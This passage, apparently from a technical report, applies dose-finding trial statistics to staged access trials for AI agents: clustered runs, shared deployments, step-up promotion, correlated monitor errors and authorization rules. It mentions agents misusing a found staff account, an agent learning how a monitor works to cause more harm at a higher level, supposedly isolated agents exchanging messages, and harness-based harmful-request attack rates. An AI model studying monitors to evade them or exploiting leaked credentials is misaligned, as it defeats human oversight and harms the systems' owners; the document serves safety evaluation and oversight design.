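Suppose the average harm rate at a level is 5% and $\rho$ is 0.1, so $\alpha = 0.45$ and $\beta = 8.55$. About 36% of tasks then have a harm rate below 1%, and about 5% have one above 20%.

The chance that $m$ runs on one task are all harmless is

$$P(\text{no harm}) = \prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{\beta+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}.$$

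Each factor is the chance that the next run is harmless after $i$ harmless ones. It rises from 95% for the first run to 95.5% for the second and 99.3% for the 59th, because each harmless run makes it more likely that the evaluators happened to pick a harmless task. Multiplying all 59 factors gives a 39% chance that every run is harmless, compared with 4.8% if the runs were independent. A test designed to pass an access level with a 5% harm rate one time in twenty would therefore pass it about two times in five.

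The same formula gives an upper bound on the harm rate. With $\rho$ held at 0.1, the chance of 59 clean runs falls to 5% when the average rate reaches about 15.5%, three times the bound the evaluators thought they had.

A common shortcut uses the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. With $m$ runs in each cluster, the variance of the observed harm rate is larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor of

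$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

For 59 runs in one cluster, the factor is 6.8, so the runs count as about 8.7 independent ones. If 8.7 independent runs are all harmless, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 29%, nearly twice the beta-binomial figure.

The two answers differ because the design effect matches only the variance of the results, while the bound depends on the chance of seeing no harm at all. If the chosen task has a harm rate of 5%, 8.7 runs on it would show no harm about 64% of the time, but 59 runs would show none only 4.8% of the time. The shortcut does not account for how much better the real runs are at revealing that a task is not harmless. The evaluators' remaining doubt is mostly about whether the task is typical.

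Even the 15.5% figure assumes that the beta distribution is roughly right. Suppose instead that every task is either perfectly safe or has one fixed harm rate, with $\rho$ still at 0.1. Then 59 clean runs can't exclude an average harm rate of 65%, because the one task that the evaluators tried might be among the safe 5%, and no calculation from those runs can rule that out.

Spreading the runs over more tasks works far better than adding runs. This table uses the beta-binomial model with a 5% average rate and $\rho = 0.1$:

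| How evaluators spread 60 runs | Chance of no harm | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence, with the same number per task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks, one run each | 4.6% | 59 |
| 12 tasks, five runs each | 7.8% | 75 |
| 6 tasks, ten runs each | 12% | 90 |
| 2 tasks, 30 runs each | 25% | 150 |
| 1 task, 60 runs | 39% | About 6,400 |

The last figure is so large because the chance of no harm falls very slowly with repeated runs on a single task. Doubling the number of independent runs squares that chance, but on one task it falls roughly in proportion to $m^{-\alpha}$, so doubling the runs here cuts it by only about a quarter.

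Clustering also affects decisions during the trial. Suppose all 20 runs in a BOIN trial's first cohort share a task and $\rho$ is 0.1. An access level with a 10% harm rate then has a 33% chance of showing no harm, which would move the trial up a level. If the runs were independent, that chance would be 12%.

### Estimating the correlation

Evaluators can't estimate $\rho$ from a single cluster, since they have no other cluster to compare it with. Results from ordinary language-model tests give some idea of its size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares standard errors that account for clusters with ones that ignore them, using Anthropic models. The clustered error was 1.10 times as large as the unclustered one on RACE-H and 3.05 times as large on DROP, two reading tests with several questions about each passage. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which asks the same maths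 questions in several languages.

These ratios and the average cluster sizes imply correlations of roughly 0.09 for RACE-H, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.54 for DROP. The correlations are for right and wrong answers rather than harm, but they suggest that 0.1 is not a pessimistic assumption.

Repeated attempts at one question also form a cluster. Miller works through a case where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which makes $\rho$ one third. Answering each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and answering it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

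Miller advises against lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its output is, to make runs more consistent. In a similar true-or-false example, setting the temperature to zero makes every repeat identical and triples the variance between questions, so $\rho$ rises from one third to 1. In an access trial at zero temperature, evaluators could repeat a task a hundred times and learn almost nothing after the first run. They would also be testing a different system from one that people use at a normal temperature.

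*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends splitting the variance in AI agents' results into differences between tasks and inconsistency within a task. The intra-cluster correlation is the share of the variance due to differences between tasks. More tasks give a better estimate of those differences, and more attempts at each task give a better estimate of the agent's inconsistency, so an early access trial needs several tasks and several attempts at each.

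*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) notes that pooling raw scores from several tasks can produce a higher correlation than any single task has, because the pooled figure also includes the differences between task averages. The paper therefore subtracts each task's average first. An access trial would have the same problem if it pooled levels 2 and 4, whose harm rates should differ anyway. Because selecting runs by their outcome can also bias the result, the paper calculates the correlation both for all runs and for only those that made a genuine attempt. Access teams should similarly report $\rho$ with and without the runs that crashed early.

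#### Clustered standard errors and random effects

Miller's *clustered standard error* needs no assumption about how harm rates vary between tasks. If $y_{i,c}$ is 1 when run $i$ in cluster $c$ ends in harm and 0 otherwise, $\bar y$ is the overall harm rate and $n$ is the number of runs, then

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE_{\text{naive}}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(y_{i,c}-\bar y)(y_{j,c}-\bar y).$$

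The extra term compares each pair of runs in the same cluster. It is large if both runs tend to fall on the same side of the average and close to zero if the runs are unrelated.

The formula fails when no run ends in harm, which is the case that matters most to an access trial. Every $y$ then equals the average, so the standard error is zero, which would imply perfect certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) describe this problem for ordinary standard errors in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They also simulated thousands of small clustered tests with known answers and found that intervals based on clustered standard errors contained the true value too rarely. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model had the right accuracy at every sample size.

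An access team should check the prior before using that version. Bowyer and colleagues estimate $\alpha+\beta$ from the data, using an exponential prior with mean 1. Under this prior, the typical $\rho$ is above one half, and the chance that $\rho$ is below 0.1 is only about 0.01%. The prior leads to cautious conclusions from clean results, but a team with good evidence of weak correlation would have trouble overcoming it.

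*GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that clustered standard errors need about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. Few access trials will have 50 testers, but 50 tasks is a reasonable aim.

A team that wants to keep a working model can add a *random effect*, a separate adjustment to the harm rate for each task or tester. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that this approach agrees with Miller's method if runs are equally alike in every cluster. If some clusters are much more uniform than others, the random-effects model applies one average level of similarity to all of them, while Miller's formula still estimates the variance directly. Random effects also add parameters to estimate, and in a small trial the answer will depend heavily on the prior.

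Whether to adjust for clustering also depends on what the owners want to know. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that the need to adjust depends on how researchers chose and assigned their subjects, and that correlation within groups isn't enough to establish it. If the 12 tasks in a trial stand in for thousands of others, differences between them add uncertainty about the agent's average harm rate, but they add none if the agent will only ever do those 12, because the trial then covers the whole population.

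Correlation can even help when evaluators compare two access levels. If they run the same tasks at levels 2 and 3, much of the difference between easy and tempting tasks cancels out. If each level's scores vary equally, a correlation of 0.5 between the task scores at the two levels halves the variance of the estimated difference between levels. Miller recommends this paired comparison for two models, and it works the same way for two access levels.

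### Runs that change one another

Every design so far relies on the assumption that a run's chance of harm depends only on its own access level. Interference breaks this assumption in a shared deployment, where the chance of harm also depends on what other runs have done, so an access level no longer has a single harm rate.

Suppose an agent working alone has a 1% chance of finding and misusing a staff account. Once one agent has done this, each later agent in the same deployment misuses the account half the time. If the agents work one after another, the harm rate depends on how many there are:

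| Runs sharing a deployment | Expected harm rate | Chance of no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 95% |
| 20 | 5.4% | 82% |
| 200 | 29% | 13% |

A cohort of 20 would usually show no harm, and a BOIN trial would then raise access. Cohorts with any harm would average about six events. With 20 independent runs at the same 5.4% rate, the chance of no harm would be only 33%.

A beta-binomial model can describe the uneven counts in a shared cohort, but it can't predict what happens with 200 agents, because the danger comes from how the agents affect one another. A shared cohort will have a lower harm rate than agents working alone if the first harmful run sets off an alarm and the system locks the account, because later agents can't misuse it. In that case, Taneja and Weber's claim that dependence can only raise the amount of evidence required would not hold.

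#### Isolating runs or counting deployments

The direct remedy is to isolate the runs, giving each a fresh copy of the environment and its own credentials, with no shared memory or message channel. In the example, this brings the harm rate back to 1% at every cohort size. Isolation requires extra computing power, set-up time and checks that it holds. The checks are necessary because the agents in OpenAI's July tests were supposed to be separate but still exchanged messages.

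Isolating agents in a trial can also produce the wrong harm rate. If customers will run 200 agents with a shared memory, a trial of isolated agents would give a harm rate of 1% for a product whose real rate is 29%.

For such a product, the evaluators should treat each deployment as one observation. They would start a complete copy of the system with its 200 agents, record whether any harm occurred, and then start another from scratch. Showing that harm occurs in fewer than 5% of deployments takes 59 harmless deployments, or 11,800 runs.

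The target harm rate also has to change when it applies to whole deployments instead of single runs. At a harm rate of 0.5% per run, 63% of 200-run deployments would include at least one harm event even if the runs were independent. Owners who applied a 5% single-run target to deployments would therefore impose a far stricter limit, perhaps without meaning to. They may also want to record the number of harm events in each deployment, because a deployment with one misused account would otherwise count the same as a deployment with 100.

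The owners could save resources by using isolated runs to reject bad access levels and testing shared deployments only at the level they hope to recommend. They could start with five agents per deployment, then increase to 20 and then 200. The number of agents would be another setting to raise step by step, like the dose of a second drug in a combination trial.

### One session raised through several levels

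A deployed agent may keep its memory and files when it receives wider permissions, so its first hour at level 3 continues from its work at levels 1 and 2. Most dose-finding designs don't cover this case because they assume that each patient receives one dose.

Some cancer drugs raise a similar question. Immunotherapies can cause cytokine release syndrome, a dangerous reaction throughout the immune system, which doctors try to prevent by giving smaller doses first. *Extending the Continual Reassessment Method to accommodate step-up dosing* (Braun and Mercier, 2022) describes a leukaemia study in which some patients received a high dose split over three days. Of these 20 patients, 1 had a severe reaction, compared with 3 of the 6 who received the high dose all at once. Doctors could also withhold the later parts if a patient developed a fever.

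Braun and Mercier extend the continual reassessment method to choose between whole schedules of rising doses. Write $\pi_k$ for the probability that a patient has had a serious side effect by the end of dose $k$. Patients who have one receive no further doses, so investigators observe later doses only in patients who tolerated the earlier ones. The probability that they can estimate for the second dose is therefore conditional:

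$$\phi_2 = \frac{\pi_2-\pi_1}{1-\pi_1}.$$

The same formula, with the subscripts moved up by one, applies to the third dose.

Suppose an AI session has a 1% chance of harm by the end of level 1, 3% by the end of level 2 and 8% by the end of level 3. The chance of harm at each level, given no harm earlier, is then 1%, 2.0% and 5.2%. A session taken through all three levels has an 8% chance of harm, but an owner looking only at level 3 might think it nearly meets a 5% target. A promotion rule should state whether its target covers one level or the whole session.

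The model uses the power curve described earlier, with an extra parameter for each dose after the first. In simulations with six schedules of three doses, 30 patients and a 25% target, it chose the best schedule 47% of the time on average. Two methods that were more complex averaged 48% and 46%, so the model's main advantage is simplicity. Braun and Mercier calculated a practical ceiling of about 57%. When every schedule was too toxic, their method stopped 75% of trials early. The method requires each dose to be given at a planned time, which suits a hospital better than an agent that may be promoted whenever it completes enough tasks.

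The model assumes that the total probability of a side effect can't fall as doses accumulate, but leaves open whether an early dose makes a later one safer. Chapman-Rounds and Pereira, in *Phase I Dose Escalation trials in cancer immunotherapy*, include this protective effect in their equation for cytokine release syndrome, where a higher current dose raises the risk and greater previous exposure lowers it. They model other side effects separately, with a risk that rises with the cumulative dose.

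For AI agents, previous exposure might lower or raise the risk of harm at the next level. An agent that has learned the rules of a company's systems may make fewer mistakes, but one that has used level 2 to learn how the monitor works may do more harm at level 3. An access trial that borrows this model should estimate the sign of the exposure effect from the data.

Chapman-Rounds and Pereira also assume that a patient's total exposure captures everything relevant about earlier doses. An equivalent total for an agent, perhaps its hours or actions at lower levels, would leave out a lot of relevant history. For example, two agents can spend the same number of hours at level 2, but only one of them may have saved an administrator's password.

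Selection can also make agents appear to become safer with experience. Suppose sessions vary in riskiness in the same way as the tasks in the beta-binomial example, with an average harm rate of 5% per task. Among sessions that have completed 20 tasks without harm, the average rate for the next task is about 1.6%. The rate is lower because the riskier sessions tended to cause harm earlier and drop out of this group, not because any agent learned to be safer.

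To separate the two, evaluators could randomly assign sessions to start fresh at level 3 or to reach it through levels 1 and 2, and keep all the promoted sessions in the analysis, including those that ended early. They could also copy an agent's memory before promotion and compare the same model at level 3 with and without that memory, an experiment that doctors cannot run on patients.

### One flaw in every run

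All the runs in a trial may use the same model, monitor and software. If one of these has a flaw that appears only under certain conditions, it may cause no harm for months and then affect every run at once. More runs under the old conditions would not have revealed it.

The earlier example of 1,000 actions with a 0.5% failure rate assumed that they were independent. If 1,000 runs with the same harm rate all fail together, the expected number of harm events doesn't change, but the possible outcomes are very different:

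| | Independent runs | Runs that all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm events | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of at least one | 99.3% | 0.5% |
| Chance of 20 or more | Less than one in a million | 0.5% |
| Chance of all 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.5% |

If the runs are independent, the owners will almost certainly see some harm and can estimate the rate. If the runs fail together, 99.5% of trials show no harm, and in the other 0.5% every run causes harm. A limit on expected harm would not distinguish between the two cases.

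A mixture of the two is harder to detect. Suppose each run has a 0.4% chance of causing harm by itself, and the entire trial also has a 0.1% chance of failing. The expected number of harm events is still about five. In 999 trials out of 1,000, the evaluators would see about four scattered events and conclude that the runs were independent. The true correlation between runs in the same trial is about 0.2, but almost all of it comes from whole-trial failure, which the evaluators have never seen.

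#### Different models often share errors

Using several models may not solve this, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied 71 models on one public set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies.

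Later studies also found that language models make correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. By the design-effect formula, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

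Kim and colleagues also showed that shared errors can cause more applicants to be rejected by every employer. They simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, although every employer still rejected the same share. Likewise, 20 monitors in an access trial could have a low average rate of missed harm while some kinds of harm get past all 20.

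A second monitor may add little if its errors are correlated with the first monitor's. If two monitors each miss 10% of harm events and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%. Kim and colleagues also found that when one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as right when it made the same mistakes, and so overstated the accuracy of weaker models. Owners of a model-based monitor should measure missed harm directly, using cases that people have already labelled.

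Using more varied models can reduce shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how much one model's text helped a program compress another's, adjusting for simple differences in which characters the models used. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 among the least varied pairs and 0.086 among the most varied, which is still above chance.

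These studies measure wrong answers, mostly without tools, so they don't show how often different agents would cause the same harm. Tieman and Markou note that memory, tools and messages between agents could make failures more or less alike, and leave this for later work. In an access trial, it makes more sense to vary the monitors and keep the tested model fixed, because an access level that is tolerable for one model may not be tolerable for another.

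#### Staggering and capping runs

If a flaw is present from the start, the first-in-human rule of making one run before the others can prevent most of the damage. In the example where all 1,000 runs fail together, the owners would stop after the first failure, and the expected number of harm events would fall from 5 to 0.005. The rule delays every new access level, but the delay is usually small compared with the time needed to set the level up.

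Staggering works less well if the cause comes and goes. Suppose the team makes its 1,000 runs in 20 batches of 50, and each batch has a separate 0.5% chance of meeting a hostile web page that makes all its agents cause harm. The chance that at least one batch fails is 9.5%. If the owners stop after the first failure, they should expect about 4.8 harm events, almost as many as before, but the worst outcome is now 50 events instead of 1,000.

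A cap on simultaneous runs limits the size of a disaster even when it barely changes the average harm. Owners can cap each batch at the number of harm events left in their budget and review it before starting the next, so that they stay within budget even if every run in the batch fails. The reviews take time, and the cap fails if harm takes longer to appear than the pause between batches. A cap also can't replace the barrier that protects outsiders, which should not depend on the model or its monitor.

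## Simulation studies: how the designs perform when assumptions fail

Statisticians usually test a dose-finding design on a computer before any patient takes part. They invent a true harm rate for every dose, and a program uses random numbers to decide which simulated patients have a toxicity. The program applies the design's rules to choose each dose from those results alone. After a thousand or more simulated trials, the statisticians compare the chosen doses with the correct ones under the invented rates. Free software such as Brock's package can run these simulations.

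### How to score a design

The main measure is how often the design chooses the right dose. Statisticians also report how often it chooses a dose that is too high, how many patients receive too much, and how often a trial stops without recommending a dose when a tolerable one exists.

An average overdose rate of 10% could mean that a few patients are overdosed in every trial or that almost everyone is overdosed in one trial out of ten. *An adaptive gBOIN design with shrinkage boundaries for phase I dose-finding trials* therefore reports the share of trials in which more than 60% or 80% of patients received a dose above the right one. An access team with a budget for harm events should want the same figure.

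With 1,000 simulated trials, a result near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between designs in one scenario may be due to chance.

Scores also depend on which doses count as correct. *The i3+3 Design for Phase I Clinical Trials* (Liu, Wang and Ji, 2019) counts any dose whose toxicity rate is within five percentage points of the target. In one scenario, the target was 10% and the six doses had rates from 5% to 15%, so every dose was acceptable. The 3+3 scored 97% and BOIN 98%, although the 3+3 chose the most toxic dose in 51% of trials and BOIN in only 12%. If the only correct choice were the highest dose with a rate at or below 10%, the 3+3 would score 11%, BOIN 18% and the continual reassessment method 24%.

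### The main designs compared

*Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* tested eleven designs with a 20% target on three toxicity curves. The third dose was the right one on every curve, with a toxicity rate of 20%. The doses just below and above it had rates of 4% and 71% on the steep curve, 6% and 42% on the middle curve, and 9% and 34% on the flat one. The table shows how often five of the designs chose the right dose, with the share of trials that chose too high a dose in brackets.

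| Design | Patients per trial | Steep curve | Middle curve | Flat curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 13–15 | 68% (2%) | 49% (19%) | 37% (28%) |
| 5+5 (a similar rule with groups of five) | 23–27 | 69% (0.1%) | 58% (11%) | 45% (21%) |
| BOIN | 21–24 | 72% (2%) | 59% (13%) | 40% (22%) |
| Continual reassessment method | 21–24 | 76% (3%) | 74% (8%) | 54% (22%) |
| Escalation with overdose control | 21–24 | 70% (20%) | 57% (33%) | 40% (51%) |

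On the steep curve, the choice of design hardly matters because a dose with a 71% toxicity rate is easy to recognise. The continual reassessment method leads most clearly on the other two curves. Only part of its advantage over the 3+3 comes from having more patients, since BOIN had just as many and did less well.

BOIN was only slightly more accurate than the 3+3 on the flat curve, but it gave fewer patients a dose above the right one (13%, compared with 24% for the 3+3 and 16% for the continual reassessment method).

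The overdose-control result is surprising because the design exists to prevent overshooting. Other simulations showed the opposite problem. In *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials*, a model with a 25% overdose limit tended to stop raising the dose too early and often missed the right dose. The limit applies to a probability from the working model, so a poorly fitting curve or prior can probably make it too loose or too strict. A 25% limit therefore may not keep overshooting to 25% of access trials.

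A simple rule can perform well if it uses the target. Liu and colleagues' i3+3 design compares the observed toxicity rate with an interval around the target. If the rate is above the interval but one fewer toxicity would have put it below, the trial stays at the same dose, because the sample is too small to justify lowering it. In their simulations of 42 scenarios with 30 patients each, the i3+3 performed about as well as BOIN and the continual reassessment method, while the 3+3 was the least safe of the seven designs.

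More recent comparisons disagree about which type of design is more accurate. *BE-BOIN* tested an interval design and a version of the continual reassessment method, both adapted for late toxicities, in simulated trials of about 76 patients. On average, the interval design selected the right dose in 55.4% of trials and the continual reassessment method in 52.0%. When the highest dose was the right one, however, the continual reassessment method selected it in 87% of trials and the interval design in 68%. In *Dose Finding Studies for Therapies with Late-Onset Safety and Efficacy Outcomes* (2022), two designs based on full models were right more often than a design from the model-assisted family, which includes BOIN.

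Both studies found that the more cautious design gave fewer patients too high a dose. In *BE-BOIN*, the continual reassessment method overdosed 3.9 more patients per trial on average. In an access trial, avoiding too high a level matters more than a few points of accuracy, because a run at too low a level has little downside.

### A badly wrong skeleton

The continual reassessment method's results depend heavily on the skeleton. *Assessment of various continual reassessment method models* (James, Symeonides and colleagues, 2021) tested six skeletons on eight true toxicity curves, four of them from real cancer trials, with 1,000 simulated trials for each combination. The right dose was the highest one with a toxicity rate of 33% or less.

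The drug AZD3514 produced the widest spread. The true rates at its five doses were 0%, 0%, 17%, 50% and 100%, so the third dose was the correct choice.

| Method | Right dose for AZD3514 | Right dose, all eight curves | Too high, all eight curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 65% | 50% | 5% |
| Conservative skeleton | 72% | 64% | 14% |
| Sigmoidal (S-shaped) skeleton | 71% | 62% | 19% |
| Step-up skeleton | 58% | 60% | 22% |
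| O'Quigley skeleton | 57% | 57% | 24% |
| Dose-linear skeleton | 36% | 56% | 31% |
| Aggressive skeleton | 35% | 54% | 29% |

James and colleagues conclude that the continual reassessment method generally outperforms the 3+3, and on average it did. But with four of the six skeletons (sets of initial guesses), it did worse than the 3+3 on the AZD3514 curve, and investigators don't know in advance which curve they face. These trials ended once a seventh patient was due at any one dose, which probably gave the initial guesses more influence than they would have in a larger trial.

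Every skeleton also chose too high a dose far more often than the 3+3 did. That doesn't make the 3+3 a cautious choice for access trials, because its effective target is about 20%. It tends to choose too low a dose when the real target is 33% and too high a dose when the target is 5% or 10%.

A skeleton that matches the true curve isn't always the best. When the true curve was sigmoidal, the matching skeleton found the right dose in 33% of trials and the conservative one in 50%. A team with good estimates of its harm rates should still simulate a few alternative skeletons.

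The formula for the curve also matters. In one scenario in *A novel model of the continual reassessment method in Phase I trial*, four versions of the method found the right dose in 51% to 74% of trials, and the paper's new model did best.

One remedy is to use several skeletons and average their estimates, giving more weight to those that fit the results better. *The Continual Reassessment Method for Multiple Toxicity Grades* credits this approach to Yin and Yuan. An access team could include one skeleton in which harm rises gradually and another in which it jumps when the AI gains write access.

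Another remedy is to limit how far earlier evidence counts. *Incorporating historical information to improve phase I clinical trial designs* (2020) adds prior guesses to interval designs and finds that the designs tolerate moderate errors in those guesses. To protect against severe errors when the dose guessed to be right is in the upper half of the range, it recommends using the guesses only up to that dose and starting with almost no assumptions above it. Access teams could use results from an older model in the same way, as evidence about levels up to the one they expect to choose but not about higher levels.

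### Targets below the usual range

Published simulations mostly use targets between 17% and 33%, but 14 of Liu and colleagues' scenarios have a target of 10%. The table shows two of them, again with the share of trials choosing too high a dose in brackets:

| Design | True rates 1%, 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% | True rates 1%, 3%, 5%, 40%, 50%, 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 28% (62%) | 74% (22%) |
| i3+3 | 45% (28%) | 83% (4%) |
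| BOIN | 52% (28%) | 79% (4%) |
| Continual reassessment method | 54% (29%) | 81% (3%) |

The correct dose is the second one in the first scenario and the third one in the second scenario. When toxicity rises gradually, the 3+3 design overshoots in most trials. The other designs overshoot much less often, but still in more than a quarter of trials.

Stopping rules also perform poorly at this target, because thirty patients are too few to distinguish a 15% toxicity rate from a 10% rate reliably. When even the lowest dose had a 15% toxicity rate, BOIN stopped without a recommendation in 36% of trials and the continual reassessment method in 39%. When the lowest dose was exactly on target at 10%, they stopped needlessly in 18% and 16% of trials, respectively.

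But a lower target doesn't always make the right dose harder to find. On the flat curve in *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*, BOIN and the continual reassessment method became less accurate as the target rose from 10% to 33%. Changing the target changes which dose is right and how far that dose is from its neighbours. The 3+3 chose the right dose only 27% of the time at a 10% target, while a version of the 5+5 designed for targets of 10% to 15% did so 43% of the time.

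These results can give a rough idea of what to expect at lower targets, because when harm is rare, the information in a trial depends mostly on the expected number of harm events. If the owners halve the target and all the true rates halve too, they need about twice as many runs. For example, the chance of seeing no harm is similar for three patients at a true rate of 20% (51%), six runs at 10% (53%) and thirty runs at 2% (55%).

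By this reasoning, 30 patients at a 10% target correspond to about 60 runs at a 5% target and 300 at a 1% target. Cohorts have to grow in the same proportion. At a 5% target, an access level with twice the target harm rate shows no harm in 12% of 20-run cohorts, which may be tolerable for one decision. At a 1% target, a level with twice the target rate shows no harm in 67% of 20-run cohorts, and reducing this to 12% would take about 104 runs per cohort.

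Measuring how severe each outcome is might reduce the number of runs needed. *A flexible dose-response modeling framework based on continuous toxicity outcomes* recommends a 1% target for a completely new drug, but it measures toxicity on a continuous scale, such as the drug's concentration in the blood. Each patient therefore provides some information about how close the dose is to causing harm. An access trial could record how much private data an agent tries to send. This would work poorly if nearly every run scored zero, and the estimate of rare severe harm would depend on the assumed shape of the distribution.

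### Outcomes that fail together

*Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* simulates each patient's outcome independently, so the scores in its table don't measure how the designs perform when outcomes are correlated. Correlation is a bigger concern in an access trial, where 20 runs may share one task, than in a hospital.

*Evaluation of Deviation From Planned Cohort Size and Operating Characteristics* found that cohorts larger or smaller than planned made little difference to how well BOIN or the continual reassessment method performed. Performance became slightly more variable when investigators changed the cohort size in response to toxicities. These results are reassuring for a team whose runs sometimes crash, but the simulations varied the number of patients, not how similar their outcomes were.

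The earlier beta-binomial example, a BOIN cohort of 20 runs that all share one task, showed how correlation can lead a trial with a 5% target to raise access wrongly. The table sets that result beside the opposite error:

| Intra-cluster correlation | Chance of raising access at a level with a 10% harm rate | Chance of lowering access at a level with a 2% harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 6% |
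| 0.1 | 33% | 9% |

Both errors become more common when runs are correlated, but the rate of wrongly raising access increases far more. If the correlation were 0.3, an access level with a 10% harm rate would show no harm in 55% of cohorts. A simulation that assumes independent runs would make an access trial look safer than it is, so the team should repeat the simulation with several values for the correlation.

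### A rule that misses slow decline

An agent in use may become less reliable after its promotion, so its owners also need a rule for taking permissions away. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated a rule that adjusts an agent's authority as its condition changes. The rule doesn't count harm events. It uses a readiness score that combines trust $T$, stability $S$ and risk $R$, each between 0 and 1:

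$$g = 0.5T + 0.3S - 0.2R.$$

The score corresponds to one of six authority levels, numbered 0 to 5, with boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. Authority rises by one level after three consecutive scores at least 0.05 above the current level's upper boundary. If the score drops by more than 0.10 in one step, authority falls immediately to the level the score supports. Otherwise it stays the same.

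This asymmetry seems sensible, because an agent should lose trust faster than it gains it. But an agent's score could fall from 0.55 to 0.15 in eight steps of 0.05 without the agent losing level 3 authority, although its final score supports only level 0.

Shihab and colleagues compared the rule with four others. One never changed the agent's authority. Another was symmetric and required three consecutive readings to move up or down a level. The remaining two applied the asymmetric rule, one to trust alone and the other to risk alone. They tested all five on the same 100 simulated histories, each 100 steps long. The agent's condition worsened at step 40 and began to recover at step 60.

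When the decline was sudden, the asymmetric rule cut authority at once, while the symmetric one took two more steps. The asymmetric rule also restored some authority sooner, after an average of 10.7 steps of recovery, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule. It made a larger share of its increases while trust was still below 0.60 (56% against 48%). The risk-only rule recovered fastest but made 24% of its increases while the agent's condition was still poor.

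Shihab and colleagues then spread the same decline over 5, 10 or 20 steps. The table shows how many of the 20 steps of poor condition the agent spent with more authority than its score supported:

| Rule | Sudden decline | Over 5 steps | Over 10 steps | Over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 19.9 | 19.1 | 17.9 | 15.4 |
| Symmetric | 9.8 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Asymmetric | 0.8 | 18.9 | 18.2 | 15.9 |

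When a decline took 10 or 20 steps, the asymmetric rule never reduced authority and did slightly worse than a rule that never changes it. It still scored above 99% for stability, because every step without a change counts as stable. The obvious fix, which Shihab and colleagues suggest but have not tested, is to lower authority whenever the score stays below the current level's boundary, however slowly it got there.

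Dose-finding designs can also be slow to detect change. BOIN, for example, pools every run at a level, so a long good record dilutes recent harm. Suppose a level has had four harm events in 200 runs, and an update then raises its true harm rate to 20%. On average, the pooled rate would take about 56 more runs, with 11 harm events, to reach the 5.95% boundary for lowering access. A separate check on the latest 20 runs would usually detect the problem much sooner.

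The authority simulation involved no real AI agent, and its levels carried no actual permissions. It also measured excess authority with the same score that controlled the rule, so it would record no excess authority if an agent became dangerous without its score changing.

### Worlds that nobody simulated

A simulation tests a design only against the conditions that its authors thought to include. Authors who propose a new design also choose the scenarios for testing it, as Liu and colleagues did for the i3+3. Randomly generated scenarios reduce this problem but still follow rules that someone wrote. *Concurrent dose-finding of a novel cancer drug*, which studied a drug given with and without a second one, used 50 random sets of toxicity curves, constrained so that the right doses with and without the second drug were the same or one level apart.

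The scenarios in these comparisons generally assume that toxicity never falls as the dose rises and that each dose's toxicity rate stays fixed during the trial. A design that does well only when these assumptions hold is a poor choice for AI agents, so an access team should add cases that break them, such as a level 3 that is safer than level 2, testers who improve with practice, or a run that leaves a password for the next run.

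AI evaluators who have already made several hundred runs at each access level in a sealed environment can also draw simulated cohorts from those records, keeping runs on the same task together. This method would preserve differences between tasks and any fall in harm at higher access levels, so nobody would need to guess them. It would still miss any kind of harm that never occurred in the recorded runs.

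## Controlled experiments: harm rates of AI agents under different access

The designs above assume that evaluators can measure a harm rate at each access level, that the rate rises with access, and that it stays the same from one cohort to the next. To test these assumptions properly, researchers would give one model the same tasks from the same starting state and vary only the access level. Few published experiments appear to do this. Most of the relevant work from 2026 changes the software around the model, the model itself or the instructions, and any of these can change the harm rate severalfold.

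### Adding tools to the same model

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, ran the experiment closest to this. They tested four OpenAI models on their own and as agents, placing each model inside five scientific research *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its instructions and connects it to tools. Each model and agent received the same 50 harmful chemistry requests, three times each. A request counted as a successful attack if at least one of the three answers gave harmful help.

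The table shows how many percentage points each harness added to the bare model's rate when the testers sent the requests as written:

| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
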